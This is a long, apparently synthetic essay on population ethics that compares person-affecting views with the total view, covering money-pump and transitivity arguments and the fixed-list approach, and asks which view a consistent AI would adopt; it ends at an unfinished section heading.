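# Would a consistent AI keep a person-affecting view of ethics or move to the total view?

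## Person-affecting views and the consistency conditions they strain

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will ever live, and how many, such as a couple's decision whether to have a child or a government policy that will change the size of the next generation. On the total view (also called the impersonal total view), one of the field's main theories, an outcome is better the greater its sum of welfare, whoever has it. Adding a happy life therefore improves the world, just as improving an existing life does. On person-affecting views, by contrast, outcomes matter only through their effects on particular people, and adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse.

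Many people hold something like a person-affecting view before reading any philosophy. But many versions of it violate the standard theory of rational choice, because they produce preferences that go in circles, change with the options available or leave outcomes unranked. An AI that made its own values consistent might therefore drop a person-affecting view as a mistake and adopt the total view, or it might keep the view in some consistent form.

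### Two claims and what follows from them

The philosopher Jan Narveson gave the intuition its best-known wording in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Narveson (1967) had already examined the inference from "if x were born, x would be happy" to "x ought to be born", pointing out that people are things one can see and hear, and that the unborn are not a special kind of people. Decades later, Narveson described the main point of the 1967 paper as being that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy but not to making happy people.

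Philosophers usually derive the slogan from two claims. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, states them as two clauses of the person-affecting restriction. The first is that if outcome A is better (or worse) than outcome B, then A is better (or worse) for at least one individual. The second is that if A is better than B for someone and worse for no one, then A is better than B. Arrhenius treats the first clause as the restriction proper and the second as a dominance condition that both supporters and critics of the restriction seem to accept.

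Nothing so far distinguishes a child who may never exist from a mother who already does. To distinguish them, we need to know whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2010) observe that the restriction's implications differ radically depending on the answer. The restriction is usually paired with the claim that existing can be neither better nor worse for a person. The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls this claim Existence Anticomparativism in his forum post *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT, 2024). The standard argument for it comes from John Broome. Suppose it were better for Alice to live than never to have lived. Then, if she had never lived, that would have been worse for her. But in that case there would have been no Alice for it to be worse for.

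The two claims together imply Narveson's neutrality. Suppose an act creates a happy person and affects nobody else. The act is not better for her, by the companion claim, and it is not better for anyone else, since it affects nobody else. By the restriction, it is therefore not better at all. The same argument with "worse" in place of "better" shows that the act is not worse either.

Broome's argument doesn't depend on the person being happy. It applies equally to someone whose life is nothing but suffering, which implies that creating her is no worse than creating nobody. Few people can accept that, so many defenders of person-affecting views adopt the Asymmetry, the view that creating miserable lives is wrong but nobody has to create happy ones. Arrhenius shows that Broome's argument also rules out an obvious defence of the Asymmetry, that existing can be worse for a person than never existing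 but never better. If existing were worse for her, never existing would have been better for her, but then there would have been no one for it to be better for. Anyone who relies on Broome's argument therefore needs some other ground for the Asymmetry.

The two claims also give rise to the non-identity problem, because they imply that creating a badly-off person is no worse than creating a different, well-off one. This matters in practice because large policies change who meets whom and when they have children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that an environmentally responsible policy will very probably bring different, better-off people into existence, rather than make the same people better off than they would have been under a reckless policy. Arrhenius describes two possible futures that are equally good for everyone now alive. In one, the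 people of the future have hellish lives, and in the other, an equal number of entirely different people have excellent lives. Given both claims, the second future is not better. The Asymmetry avoids this conclusion, but it no longer helps when Arrhenius replaces the hellish lives with lives barely worth living.

The total view handles all of these cases easily. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, writes the value of a population as the number of people in it multiplied by their average welfare, with the zero point usually set where life becomes worth living. But this implies that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better, which Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view can also require great sacrifices from those alive today. Thornley, in *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, imagines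 that the present generation could reduce its own wonderful lives to ones barely worth living to raise the chance of a future containing a hundred quadrillion wonderful lives. If we maximize expected total welfare, we must make the sacrifice even when it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. A large part of the appeal of person-affecting views is that they mostly avoid such demands.

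### The Alice case

A case with three possible worlds shows the problem with the intuition. In World 1, Alice never exists. In World 2, she is slightly happy, with a welfare of 20. In World 3, she is very happy, with a welfare of 80. The worlds are otherwise identical. On the total view, World 3 is best and World 1 is worst.

To someone with the person-affecting intuition, World 1 and World 2 seem equally good because they differ only in whether Alice exists. World 1 and World 3 seem equally good for the same reason. But Alice exists in both World 2 and World 3 and is much better off in World 3, so World 3 is better than World 2. If "equally good" is transitive, the first two judgments imply that World 2 and World 3 are equally good, which contradicts the third. Greaves, who credits the argument to Broome and runs it with welfare levels of 5 and 100, calls the principle that adding a person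 in this way leaves the world equally good "all but self-contradictory".

Arrhenius constructs a cycle using only "better than", so the problem does not come from a careless use of the word "equally". The cycle relies on a view he calls strict comparativism, which counts only the people who exist in both of the outcomes being compared. This is probably close to what most people have in mind when they first agree with Narveson's slogan. Suppose outcome A contains the x-people at welfare 20 and the y-people at 10, B contains the y-people at 20 and the z-people at 10, and C contains the z-people at 20 and the x-people at 10. Only the y-people exist in both A and B, and they are better off in B, so B is better than A. In the same way, C is better than B, and A is better than C.

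### The conditions on consistent preference

In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents who choose between gambles, where a gamble gives each of several outcomes some probability. If an agent's preferences meet four conditions, then its choices fit a single utility function weighted by probabilities, and the agent is an expected-utility maximizer. The converse holds as well, so an agent that violates any of the four is not one. Abram Demski glosses the resulting rule as "best-average-case decision making". The conditions, or axioms, are these:

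- Completeness: of any two outcomes, one is better or the two are equally good. Offered a week in the mountains or a week by the sea, a traveller prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. Someone who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as juice, likes tea at least as much as juice.
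- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Between winning $100 and winning nothing there are odds at which the bet is worth the same to you as $10 in the hand.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, so long as the rest of the gamble stays the same. If you would rather have a bicycle than a radio, you would rather hold a raffle ticket for the bicycle.

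A person can lack a preference between two options either by being indifferent or by having a preferential gap. Suppose a graduate cannot decide between a job in Oslo and a job in Lisbon. If the graduate is indifferent, an extra $10 a year from the Oslo employer should settle the matter. Most likely it won't, and the two jobs then form a preferential gap, meaning they are neither ranked nor equally good, so slightly improving one need not make it preferred. Completeness rules out such gaps, so it requires more than choosing something when a choice is forced.

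A further condition, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that adding or removing other options should not change how two options compare. EJT illustrates it with an old story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who orders apple pie when the choice is apple or blueberry. When the waiter says there is also cherry, Morgenbesser switches to blueberry. A ranking or permission that changes in this way is menu-dependent. The condition is not on von Neumann and Morgenstern's list, but an expected-utility maximizer satisfies it automatically, because its utility function assigns each outcome a number that doesn't depend on what else is available.

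The Alice case strains transitivity, completeness and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It involves no risk, so it doesn't bear on continuity or the independence axiom for gambles.

### Four families and their verdicts on Alice

Most philosophers who defend person-affecting views know about the contradiction and have built theories that avoid it. Four kinds of theory recur in the literature. On presentism, only people who exist now count. On actualism, only people who actually exist in the past, present or future count. On necessitarianism, only people who will exist whatever we choose count. On harm minimisation, the best outcome is the one with the least harm. A person's harm in an outcome is the amount by which her welfare falls short of the most she could have had, and she suffers no harm in outcomes where she does not exist.

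The table shows how each family applies to Alice before she exists. It uses Greaves's assumption that the first three families add up the welfare of the people who count.

| View | All three worlds available | Only Worlds 1 and 2 | Only Worlds 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 3 best, then 2, then 1 | 2 better | 3 better |
| Presentism | all equal | equal | equal |
| Actualism | all equal if Alice never exists; 3 best, then 2, then 1 if she does | equal if Alice never exists; 2 better if she does | 3 better |
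| Necessitarianism | all equal | equal | 3 better |
| Harm minimisation | 1 and 3 tie, 2 worse | equal | 3 better |

Presentism avoids the contradiction but has a serious drawback, which is that its ranking of the worlds depends on when we ask. Before Alice exists, a presentist has no reason to spend a penny for Alice's sake to move from World 2 to World 3, even if she is certain to exist. Once she is alive, the presentist does have a reason. Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of the view.

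Under actualism, the ranking of worlds depends on which world comes about, which makes it awkward for an agent to use the ranking to decide which world to bring about. Greaves treats this as a structural fault, arguing that whether one outcome is better than another should not depend on which of them is actual.

Necessitarianism sensibly ranks World 3 above World 2 when those are the only options. But if World 1 is also an option, Alice's existence depends on the choice, so her welfare no longer counts, and it makes no difference whether it is 20 or 80.

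Harm minimisation gives a better answer when all three worlds are available. In World 2 Alice falls 60 short of what she could have had, while Worlds 1 and 3 contain no harm, so a harm minimiser will create a very happy Alice or no Alice. But the view ranks World 2 equal to World 1 when World 3 is unavailable and below World 1 when World 3 is available. The philosopher Jacob Ross calls the general difficulty the "problem of improvable life avoidance": we would have a reason not to create someone with a wonderful life merely because we could have given her a slightly better one.

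Greaves finds a more radical approach in David Heyd and Ralf Bader. On Heyd's version, two outcomes with different populations are incomparable. World 3 is then better than World 2, but neither can be ranked against World 1. This avoids contradiction but rules out too many comparisons. If adding one person to the world would turn everybody else's life from bliss to hell, Heyd's version implies that the world with the extra person is still not worse.

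### Narrow and wide, good and permissible

Views within a family can still differ over the non-identity problem. Thornley describes a choice between creating Healthy, with a welfare of 100, and creating a different person, Unhealthy, with a welfare of 1. On narrow views we may create either, since neither exists in the other outcome. Wide views treat the two as counterparts and compare their welfare as if they were the same person, so we must create Healthy. Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations* develops a wide harm-minimisation view designed to solve the non-identity problem and avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

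Wide views give the more believable answer, but they strain the restriction that motivated the approach. Thornley notes that they require us to create Healthy even though, if the companion claim is true, doing so is better for nobody. Parfit (2017) uses "wide" in an older sense in *Future people, the non-identity problem, and person-affecting principles*, where a principle is wide if it recognises "existential benefits", so that coming into existence can itself benefit a person. A wide view in Thornley's sense need not accept this. The distinction makes no difference in Alice's case, because she is the same person in World 2 and World 3 and has no counterpart in World 1.

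The distinction between goodness and permissibility matters more for her. The claims so far have been about which worlds are better than others, but a person-affecting view can instead be a claim about what we are permitted to do. *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* (2024) defines it as the view that, all else equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would enjoy good lives. Someone who holds this view can grant that World 3 is better than World 1 and still deny that anyone must bring World 3 about.

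Stated as permissions, the judgments about Alice no longer contradict each other. Given Worlds 1 and 2, or Worlds 1 and 3, we may choose either. Given Worlds 2 and 3, we must choose World 3. Transitivity doesn't rule out this combination, because "both are permissible" does not mean "both are equally good". When all three worlds are available, the natural verdict is that Worlds 1 and 3 are permissible and World 2 is not, so whether we may choose World 2 depends on the other options. The move to permissibility therefore avoids the conflict with transitivity but creates one with the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also leaves the general difficulties of population ethics in place. The field's impossibility theorems show that no theory can satisfy certain sets of attractive principles, and Greaves reports that Arrhenius has proved versions that replace "is better than" with "ought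 to choose rather than".

### Ways out

Something in the original reasoning about Alice has to go, and there are five candidates.

An agent could accept that its pairwise judgments form a circle, keep them all, and give up transitivity. Larry Temkin often presents betterness as a single relation that is not transitive. The standard worry is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent finds acceptable one by one but that together leave it worse off by its own standards.

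It could instead let the ranking vary with the options available, as necessitarians and harm minimisers do. Greaves thinks this reading fits Temkin's considerations at least as well as intransitivity does. The ranking can be orderly within any one set of options, but this approach violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Calling some pairs of worlds unranked gives up completeness. World 1 is then neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as World 2 or World 3. World 3 can still be better than World 2 because preferential gaps, unlike equality, are not transitive. A defender of this option need not go as far as Heyd, and could leave only some comparisons between different populations unranked.

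An agent could also stop counting Alice. On a fixed-list view, the utility function includes only the welfare of people on a list settled in advance, such as everyone alive today. If Alice is not on the list, all three worlds are equal on every menu. Such an agent can satisfy every condition above. But it no longer judges that a very happy Alice is better than a slightly happy one, and for many people that judgment was part of the view they wanted to save.

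Finally, an agent could count Alice's existence as a gain for her and reject the companion claim. To make sense of this, Arrhenius suggests imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Alice's well-being. Offered a choice between a happy life for Alice and no Alice, the angel would plausibly choose the life, and "better for Alice" need mean nothing more than that. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Better to be than not to be?*, defend such comparisons by analysing value in terms of fitting attitudes, and argue that this analysis implies nothing absurd about people who never exist. If a happy existence is a gain, and a happier one is a larger gain, then World 3 is better for Alice than World 2, and World 2 is better for her than World 1. The agent can then keep the restriction while ranking the worlds as the total view does. Thornley points out that total utilitarianism satisfies the restriction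 once we drop the companion claim. The two camps therefore disagree more about the companion claim, and about whose gains count, than about the restriction itself.

### Why the question arises for an AI

Human beings rarely face a clean choice among Alice's three worlds. Parents cannot choose to have a child with a welfare of 80. An AI that creates or runs other minds might come much closer to such a choice. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that many of our moral intuitions rest on assumptions about human nature that need not hold for digital minds, which somebody could mass-produce. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* adds that such minds could become far more numerous than human beings because they take so much less time to make. A system with enough computing power and control over the design could choose how many minds to run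 and how happy to make them. If those minds are conscious, every such choice is a case like Alice's. According to the *Summary*, if adding happy people is good, we should probably create digital minds, and if it is not, whether to create them depends on the other effects of doing so.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists the question of which digital minds we should allow ourselves to create as an open problem, and warns that early decisions could have lasting effects on the welfare of digital minds. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) applies results from population ethics to the objective functions that designers might give an AI. It explains that no such function can satisfy certain plausible principles all at once, because together they generate a cycle of world states in which each must be better than the next.

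The choice of view also matters for decisions unrelated to digital minds. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers whether to launch a superintelligence that might kill everyone, counting only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without it and about 1,400 years with it, if the launch succeeds and medicine can hold their risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance of annihilation, an immediate launch raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%. From an impersonal perspective, the launch also puts at risk all the generations that might otherwise have lived, which the 97% threshold doesn't count.

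## The case that consistency favours the total view

*Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives a common argument for the total view, which is that happy people are good and having more of a good thing makes an outcome better, other things being equal. Someone with a person-affecting view can reply that a good thing has to be good for somebody, and that existing is no gain for the person who exists. The two sides then have little left to say to each other. Arguments from consistency instead start from judgments that most people on the person-affecting side already accept, and are meant to show that nobody can consistently hold them all.

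### Three trades

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2022) built such an argument on the Alice case in *Person-affecting intuitions can often be money pumped*. It concerns an agent that thinks improving Alice's life is good if she is going to exist anyway, but is neutral about whether she exists. The agent starts in World 1, where Alice never exists, and then receives three offers in order.

1. A trader offers the agent $0.01 to move from World 1 to World 2. The agent is neutral about Alice's existence, so the cent decides the matter and it accepts.
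2. Alice is now going to exist. For $1.00 the agent can move from World 2 to World 3, where she will be very happy instead of slightly happy. The agent pays.
3. The trader offers $0.01 to move from World 3 to World 1. The agent is again neutral about Alice's existence, so it accepts.

The agent is back in World 1 and $0.98 poorer. A hundred rounds would cost it $98. The cents make it strictly prefer trades 1 and 3, since an indifferent agent might decline them. Nobody dies in trade 3, because all three trades happen before Alice exists. Shah stresses that the view under attack permits preventing a happy person's existence but not killing her.

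A defender of the person-affecting view could reply that new happy lives count, but for less. Shah considers a view on which they count at a tenth. Suppose a very happy Alice is worth 2 utilons (arbitrary units of value) before the discount. The agent moves from World 1 to World 2 for free, then gives up 1 utilon to move to World 3, because Alice will now exist and her happiness counts in full. But once the agent can again choose whether she exists, her happiness counts for only 0.2, so the agent accepts 0.5 utilons to return to World 1, for a net loss of 0.5 utilons.

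If the welfare levels are 20 and 80 and the agent gives new lives weight *w*, it will pay up to 20*w* to move from World 1 to World 2 and up to 60 to move from World 2 to World 3, and it will demand at least 80*w* to return to World 1. A trader who gets the best price on each trade therefore gains 20*w* + 60 − 80*w*, or 60(1 − *w*), on every circuit. This gain is 54 when *w* is one tenth and falls to zero only when *w* is 1, the weight the total view gives to new lives.

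### Which views fall for it

Thornley replied in a comment under Shah's post that each of the four families can avoid completing the cycle of trades. A presentist takes the cent in trade 1 but refuses trade 2, because Alice doesn't exist yet and her happiness isn't worth a dollar to the presentist. A necessitarian also refuses trade 2, because Alice's existence still depends on what the agent chooses. A harm minimiser refuses trade 1, because Alice is harmed in World 2 and not in World 1.

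An actualist may refuse trade 3, because Alice will then actually exist and her welfare will count. But this defence is weaker than the others, because actualism doesn't require the agent to refuse. If the actualist accepts trade 3, Alice never exists, her welfare never counts, and the extra cent makes accepting seem permissible too.

Shah agreed that most published theories can't be money-pumped, and said that the post was for people who hold the ordinary intuition and haven't read the literature. He described the families of theories other than actualism to someone new to population ethics, who found all of them ridiculous and the view that can be money-pumped more intuitive, though one person's reaction is very little evidence.

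Thornley seems right to reply that the money pump gives people a reason to move to a person-affecting view that traders cannot exploit, and that other arguments are needed to persuade them to give up person-affecting views altogether.

### Seeing the later trades coming

Michael St. Jules, another commenter, objected that an agent with any foresight would decline trade 1 if it expected trade 2 to follow. Shah answered by distinguishing local from global decision rules. A local rule, the kind Shah's pump targets, judges each trade as it arrives and compares only the world the agent has with the world on offer. A global rule chooses a whole plan at the start.

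A global rule would choose among four plans:

- Refuse trade 1, and stay in World 1 with no change in money.
- Take trade 1 and stop, in World 2 with a gain of $0.01.
- Take trades 1 and 2 and stop, in World 3 with a loss of $0.99.
- Take all three trades, and return to World 1 with a loss of $0.98.

No sensible agent picks the last plan, because refusing trade 1 leads to the same world with more money. Planning ahead therefore protects the agent's money, but it doesn't settle which of the other three plans to choose, because the agent's original judgments about them form a cycle: World 2 with an extra cent is better than World 1, World 3 at a cost of $0.99 is better than World 2 with an extra cent, and World 1 at no cost is better than World 3 at a cost of $0.99.

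This fits Shah's own account of the argument. He separates how to evaluate outcomes from how to make decisions over time, and says the trades only illustrate a point about evaluation. The underlying principle is transitivity.

A global rule can choose among the worlds by ignoring any happy person who doesn't exist in all of them. Then only the money matters, so the agent takes trade 1 and stops. Alice ends up only slightly happy, when a dollar would have made her very happy. Lukas Gloor suggested instead that the agent refuse trade 1 whenever World 3 is possible, which makes the verdict on World 2 depend on which other worlds are available. Shah granted that an agent could avoid the money pump by creating only people whose preferences it had satisfied as well as it could.

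St. Jules also doubted that failures of local rules tell us much, because nobody should want to follow a local rule. People who did would neglect their education, and many would stop working, because they work only to buy things later. And if the agent isn't sure that trades 2 and 3 will come, taking trade 1 is a gamble. Losing that gamble looks much like the ordinary bad luck of an expected-utility maximizer who buys something, learns more and sells at a loss. These are good reasons not to treat the pump as a practical danger, but they don't remove the circle among the three plans.

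The timing of the offers also matters. Suppose trade 2 comes only after Alice's birth. Presentists and necessitarians who took trade 1 will now pay the dollar, because Alice exists and her welfare counts. They will then refuse trade 3, which would now mean killing her. They therefore never complete the circuit, but they finish in World 3 with $0.99 less, which before her birth they would have ranked below staying in World 1. If they foresee this, they should refuse trade 1 to avoid spending the dollar later. Harm minimisers who don't expect trade 2 will take trade 1 and find that they were wrong about their options.

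Ben Millwood, commenting two years later, found this behaviour unreasonable. A moral view's verdict shouldn't change merely because time has passed, and the view shouldn't lead people to sabotage their own later choices. If trade 2 arrives while Alice's mother is in labour, a presentist has to find out whether Alice has been born yet to know whether she counts. St. Jules replied that only presentism has that problem, and that restricting one's own later choices can be sensible. For example, someone might enjoy being a mediocre parent but prefer having no children to doing the hard work of being a good parent, and know that any child of theirs should have a good parent. That person can reasonably decide not to have a child, and no child is worse off for it.

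Other commenters wanted to block trade 3 by treating the move from a happy person to no person as a loss while still treating the opposite move as neutral. Shah agreed that this view escapes the pump, but objected that its advice depends on which outcome we treat as the default. Preventing human extinction is enormously important if we describe it as stopping a move from many happy people to none, but it has no value if we describe it as a move from no people to many happy people.

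St. Jules also replied that a series of trades can exploit the total view itself. Suppose a lottery pays 2 units of welfare with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. An agent that maximizes expected total welfare, with no upper limit on the total, would pay to exchange a half-size version of this lottery for the full one. Any prize it then draws is finite, so it would pay again to exchange the prize for a fresh half-size lottery. It would then hold the same kind of lottery it started with, minus two fees. Capping utility removes the problem, but then the agent no longer simply adds up welfare. Anyone who rejects a moral view because some conceivable series of trades exploits it would have to reject this form of the total view too.

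### Francis's two arguments

Thornley, posting as EJT, sets out two arguments from the philosopher Tomi Francis that involve no trades, and thinks person-affecting views have more trouble with these. In the first, a hundred people already exist and we can create ten billion more. The numbers below are welfare levels.

| Outcome | The hundred existing people | Ten billion extra people |
|---|---|---|
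| A | 40 | do not exist |
| B | 41 | 41 |
| C | 40 | 100 |

B seems better than A, because each of the hundred gains a unit and all the extra people have good lives. C seems better than B, because the hundred lose 1 unit each, or 100 in total, while the ten billion gain 59 units each, or 590 billion in total. By transitivity, C is better than A. The hundred have the same welfare in A and C, so the two outcomes differ only in that C contains ten billion additional happy people. Adding happy people can therefore make the world better.

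This argument doesn't rely on the claim that existing is a benefit, or that more good things are always better. So the person-affecting restriction and its companion claim don't identify a faulty premise here as they do in the simple thought that happy people are good.

The second argument is about who comes to exist, with the number of people held fixed. Adam already exists, and we can create either Eve or Steve.

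| Outcome | Adam | Eve | Steve |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 99 | 100 | does not exist |
| E | 100 | 99 | does not exist |
| F | 99 | does not exist | 1 |

D and E are equally good, because they only swap the welfare levels of Adam and Eve, who matter equally. E is better than F, because Adam is better off in E, and E contains Eve at 99 instead of Steve at 1. So D is better than F. Since Adam has 99 in both D and F, creating Eve, who is happier, is better than creating Steve, who is barely happy. Anyone who hoped to accept the non-identity problem as an odd but harmless implication of the person-affecting view has to reject one of these steps.

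Francis (2021), in *Anonymity and Non-Identity Cases*, gives a version with less extreme numbers and scales it up. In the first future, the seven billion people now alive have a welfare of 80 and seven billion future people have 60. In the second, the people now alive have 60 and a different seven billion future people have 40. If replacing any number of people at 40 with as many different people at 80 never makes the world better, then, by the same reasoning, the first future is no better than the second. That is very hard to accept, since both the people now alive and the people who come after them are much worse off in the second future.

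Francis allows some populations to be unranked, so the paper's argument doesn't assume completeness. It does assume transitivity, and that the comparison between two populations doesn't depend on what else is available. The original Alice argument relied on the claim that adding Alice leaves the world equally good, and a defender could say instead that the two worlds are unranked. Francis's arguments don't rely on that claim of equal goodness.

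The paper also proves a stronger principle, which Francis calls Anonymity. It says that any two populations with the same pattern of welfare are equally good, whoever is in them. The proof assumes that it is always better to create a better-off person than a different, worse-off one. Replacing someone with a different person at the same level should then leave the world equally good, because the slightest increase in either person's welfare would make it better to create that person. If two populations have the same welfare levels and no members in common, we can turn one into the other by replacing people one at a time, so by transitivity they are equally good. If the populations overlap, we can compare each of them with a third population that has the same welfare levels but shares no members with either.

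Anonymity rules out an attractive compromise, the view that creating happier people matters but less than benefiting the same people. Parfit had already shown that this compromise leads to either cycles or menu dependence. Francis's proof extends that result to every view that accepts the starting principle and rejects Anonymity.

### What each restriction has to deny

The table shows how the earlier definitions apply to both arguments if only the hundred people and Adam are on the fixed list and harm minimisation takes its narrow form, without counterparts.

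| View | In the first argument | In the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list or presentism | C is not better than B | D and E are not equally good |
| Necessitarianism | C is not better than B while A is an option | D and E are not equally good while F is an option |
| Harm minimisation | B is not better than A while C is an option | E is not better than F while D is an option |
| Different populations unranked | B is not better than A | E is not better than F |
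| Counting only people in both outcomes | Betterness is not transitive | Betterness is not transitive |

Each row of the table has an unwelcome consequence. If only people on a fixed list count, the ten billion are left out, so a gain of 59 units for each of them can't outweigh the loss of a single unit for each of a hundred people on the list. If different populations are unranked, then making every existing person better off and adding only good lives is not an improvement.

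Harm minimisers can say that B wrongs the ten billion when C is available, because they have only 41 and could have had 100. Thornley finds this unconvincing because the extra people in B have good lives and the same welfare as everyone else. They are harmed only in the technical sense that a stranger is harmed by being given £10 instead of £11. It would be strange to choose A on those grounds, since the existing people would be worse off and the extra people would never exist.

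Actualism is missing from the table because its verdicts depend on which outcome comes about. St. Jules pointed out a surprising consequence of this in the discussion of Shah's post. If we choose A, only the hundred count, and B would have been better for them. If we choose B, the ten billion count too, and C would have been better overall. C is the only option that still looks best after we choose it, so an actualist who wants to stand by the choice has to create the ten billion happy people.

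Francis's arguments are only about what is better, so a person-affecting view about what we may choose can accept both of their conclusions. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley tries to rule out this response with separate cases about what we may choose.

### Why advocates give up neutrality

The pump and Francis's arguments show that some judgment must be given up, but they don't establish which. Francis acknowledges that readers who find Anonymity incredible might conclude that they should give up transitivity or let betterness depend on the options. Shah is even more cautious: he does not claim that the total view is correct, and says he wouldn't be surprised to end up, after long reflection, with a view that includes something like the person-affecting intuition.

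Advocates of the total view think we lose least by giving up neutrality about new lives. They see transitivity as close to part of what "better" means. Devin Kalish, in the same discussion, recounted an argument for transitivity from the philosopher Michael Huemer that doesn't involve money. Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. Take all three together and replace each with the outcome that is better than it: A with C, B with A, and C with B. Each replacement is an improvement, so the whole should have improved. But it contains the same three outcomes as before, so it would have to be better than itself. This assumes that outcomes keep their value when we combine them. Someone with a person-affecting view could question that, because the value they assign to an outcome depends on which people it shares with the alternatives.

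The case for giving up neutrality also depends on how firmly people hold it. In nine experiments with 5,776 participants, Lucius Caviola and colleagues (*Population ethical intuitions*) found that people did not regard creating lives worth living as morally neutral. But participants also thought that a population needed more happy than unhappy people to be good overall, whereas the total view weighs happiness and suffering equally. Dean Spears (2020) reported that nearly three-quarters of participants saw a reason to create a person just because that person would have a happy life. A 2023 reply listed on PhilPeople argues that confounding factors invalidate Spears's study. Neutrality may be less common than Narveson's slogan suggests, but the surveys don't show that people accept the total view.

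Chapter 4 of Nick Beckstead's dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), gives the most thorough comparison of the views' drawbacks. Beckstead describes person-affecting views by which people they treat as "extra". Strict versions ignore the interests of extra people with good lives, and moderate versions give them less weight. Asymmetric versions, whether strict or moderate, give full weight to the interests of extra people whose lives are not worth living.

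Strict person-affecting views have trouble with extinction. If everyone freely agreed to have no children, and everyone alive became slightly better off, then on a strict view this would be an improvement, and the end of humanity would be no loss in itself. A strict asymmetric view also implies that a future in which almost everyone has an excellent life, and a very few have lives not worth living, is worse than no future at all, because the good lives add nothing that could offset the bad ones.

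Moderate views avoid most of this, because even heavily discounted lives add up when there are enough of them, but the discount is hard to choose. Beckstead uses a case of Parfit's in which one medical programme treats pregnant women and another advises women to delay conception, and each would prevent a thousand children from having the same disability. The first programme helps children who will exist anyway, while the second changes which children exist. The two seem equally good, but giving new lives half weight makes the first about twice as good, so a moderate view has to give new lives a high weight to avoid that result.

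Another case supports giving new lives less weight. A philanthropist can either restore sight to ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. Curing the blind people seems better, which is hard to explain if new lives have a high weight. Beckstead finds no weight that handles both cases well.

Giving new people's welfare a low weight also causes problems. If the discount applies to misery too, it can be better to create a child who will suffer terribly than to let an existing person suffer from something milder. If misery keeps its full weight, the view requires absurd caution. Suppose a mother can have one of two children. The first has a 95% chance of a flourishing life, worth 100, and a 5% chance of a bad one, worth −100. The second is certain to have a neutral life, worth 0. With good lives at a weight of 5%, the first option is worth 0.95 ×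 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100, or −0.25, so on this view she should choose the neutral life.

Beckstead's survey leaves out the rival theories of Meacham and Bader, and Beckstead admits that a different selection of cases could have produced a different result. The total view also has a problem, since it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Beckstead thinks person-affecting views don't really solve that problem, because they don't rank two distant futures made up entirely of extra people.

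Giving new lives less weight might also make little difference to what we should do. Beckstead argues that shaping the far future would still be very important if new lives had a weight of only 1%. In *It's Good To Create Happy People*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) says there could be 10^52 or more future people, and 1% of 10^52 is still 10^50.

Beckstead proposes to preserve the appeal of the person-affecting restriction with a different principle, that an outcome is good only insofar as it is good for particular people in it. This principle still explains why a policy that benefits nobody has no value. It doesn't require comparing existence with non-existence, so Broome's argument about Alice doesn't apply. It also allows a happy life to count in favour of the world that contains it. The main intuition it gives up concerns the philanthropist, who may now have to pay for ten new children and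 leave ten people blind. Beckstead concedes that this is hard to believe, but thinks the alternatives are harder to believe.

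## The case for counting only a fixed list of people

The fixed-list view lets an agent stay neutral about new lives and still satisfy every condition of expected-utility theory. If L is the list, here everyone alive today, and w_i(x) is the lifetime welfare of person i in outcome x, the value of x is

U(x) = Σ w_i(x), summed over every person i on L.

The agent values a gamble at the average of U over its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

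### Checking the conditions

The ranking is complete because, of any two sums, either one is larger or they are equal. It is transitive because if one sum is at least as large as a second, and the second is at least as large as a third, then the first is at least as large as the third. U(x) depends only on the list and the facts about x, so adding or removing other options doesn't change it.

The agent meets the two conditions on gambles because it values a gamble by the average of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and C is worth 0, a 40% chance of A with C otherwise is exactly as good as B, as continuity requires. If A and B are each combined with the same chance of C, C contributes the same amount to both averages, so their order stays the same, as independence requires. The one reservation is that St. Jules's lottery with an infinite expected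 value could still be used to exploit this agent if a listed person's welfare had no upper limit.

In the Alice case, Alice is not on the list and everyone else's welfare is the same in all three worlds, so the worlds are equally good. In Shah's money pump, the agent takes the first cent and then refuses to pay for World 3, as a presentist would.

Francis's first case, with a hundred existing people and ten billion possible ones, gives these totals:

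| Outcome | Fixed list | Total view |
|---|---|---|
| A: the hundred at 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| B: everyone at 41 | 4,100 | 410,000,004,100 |
| C: the hundred at 40, the rest at 100 | 4,000 | 1,000,000,004,000 |

On the fixed list B is best and A ties with C, so the agent accepts Francis's first step and rejects the second.

A fixed list also protects the people on it from being replaced. The forum post *Repugnance and replacement* points out that many views, including many person-affecting ones, in principle endorse killing humans and replacing them with far better-off beings, even if the humans would have had excellent lives. On the total view, ignoring side effects, replacing eight billion happy people with eighty billion happier digital minds is an enormous improvement. An agent whose fixed list contains only those eight billion people would count their deaths as losses and give no weight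 to the digital minds' happiness.

### Why an agent would freeze its list

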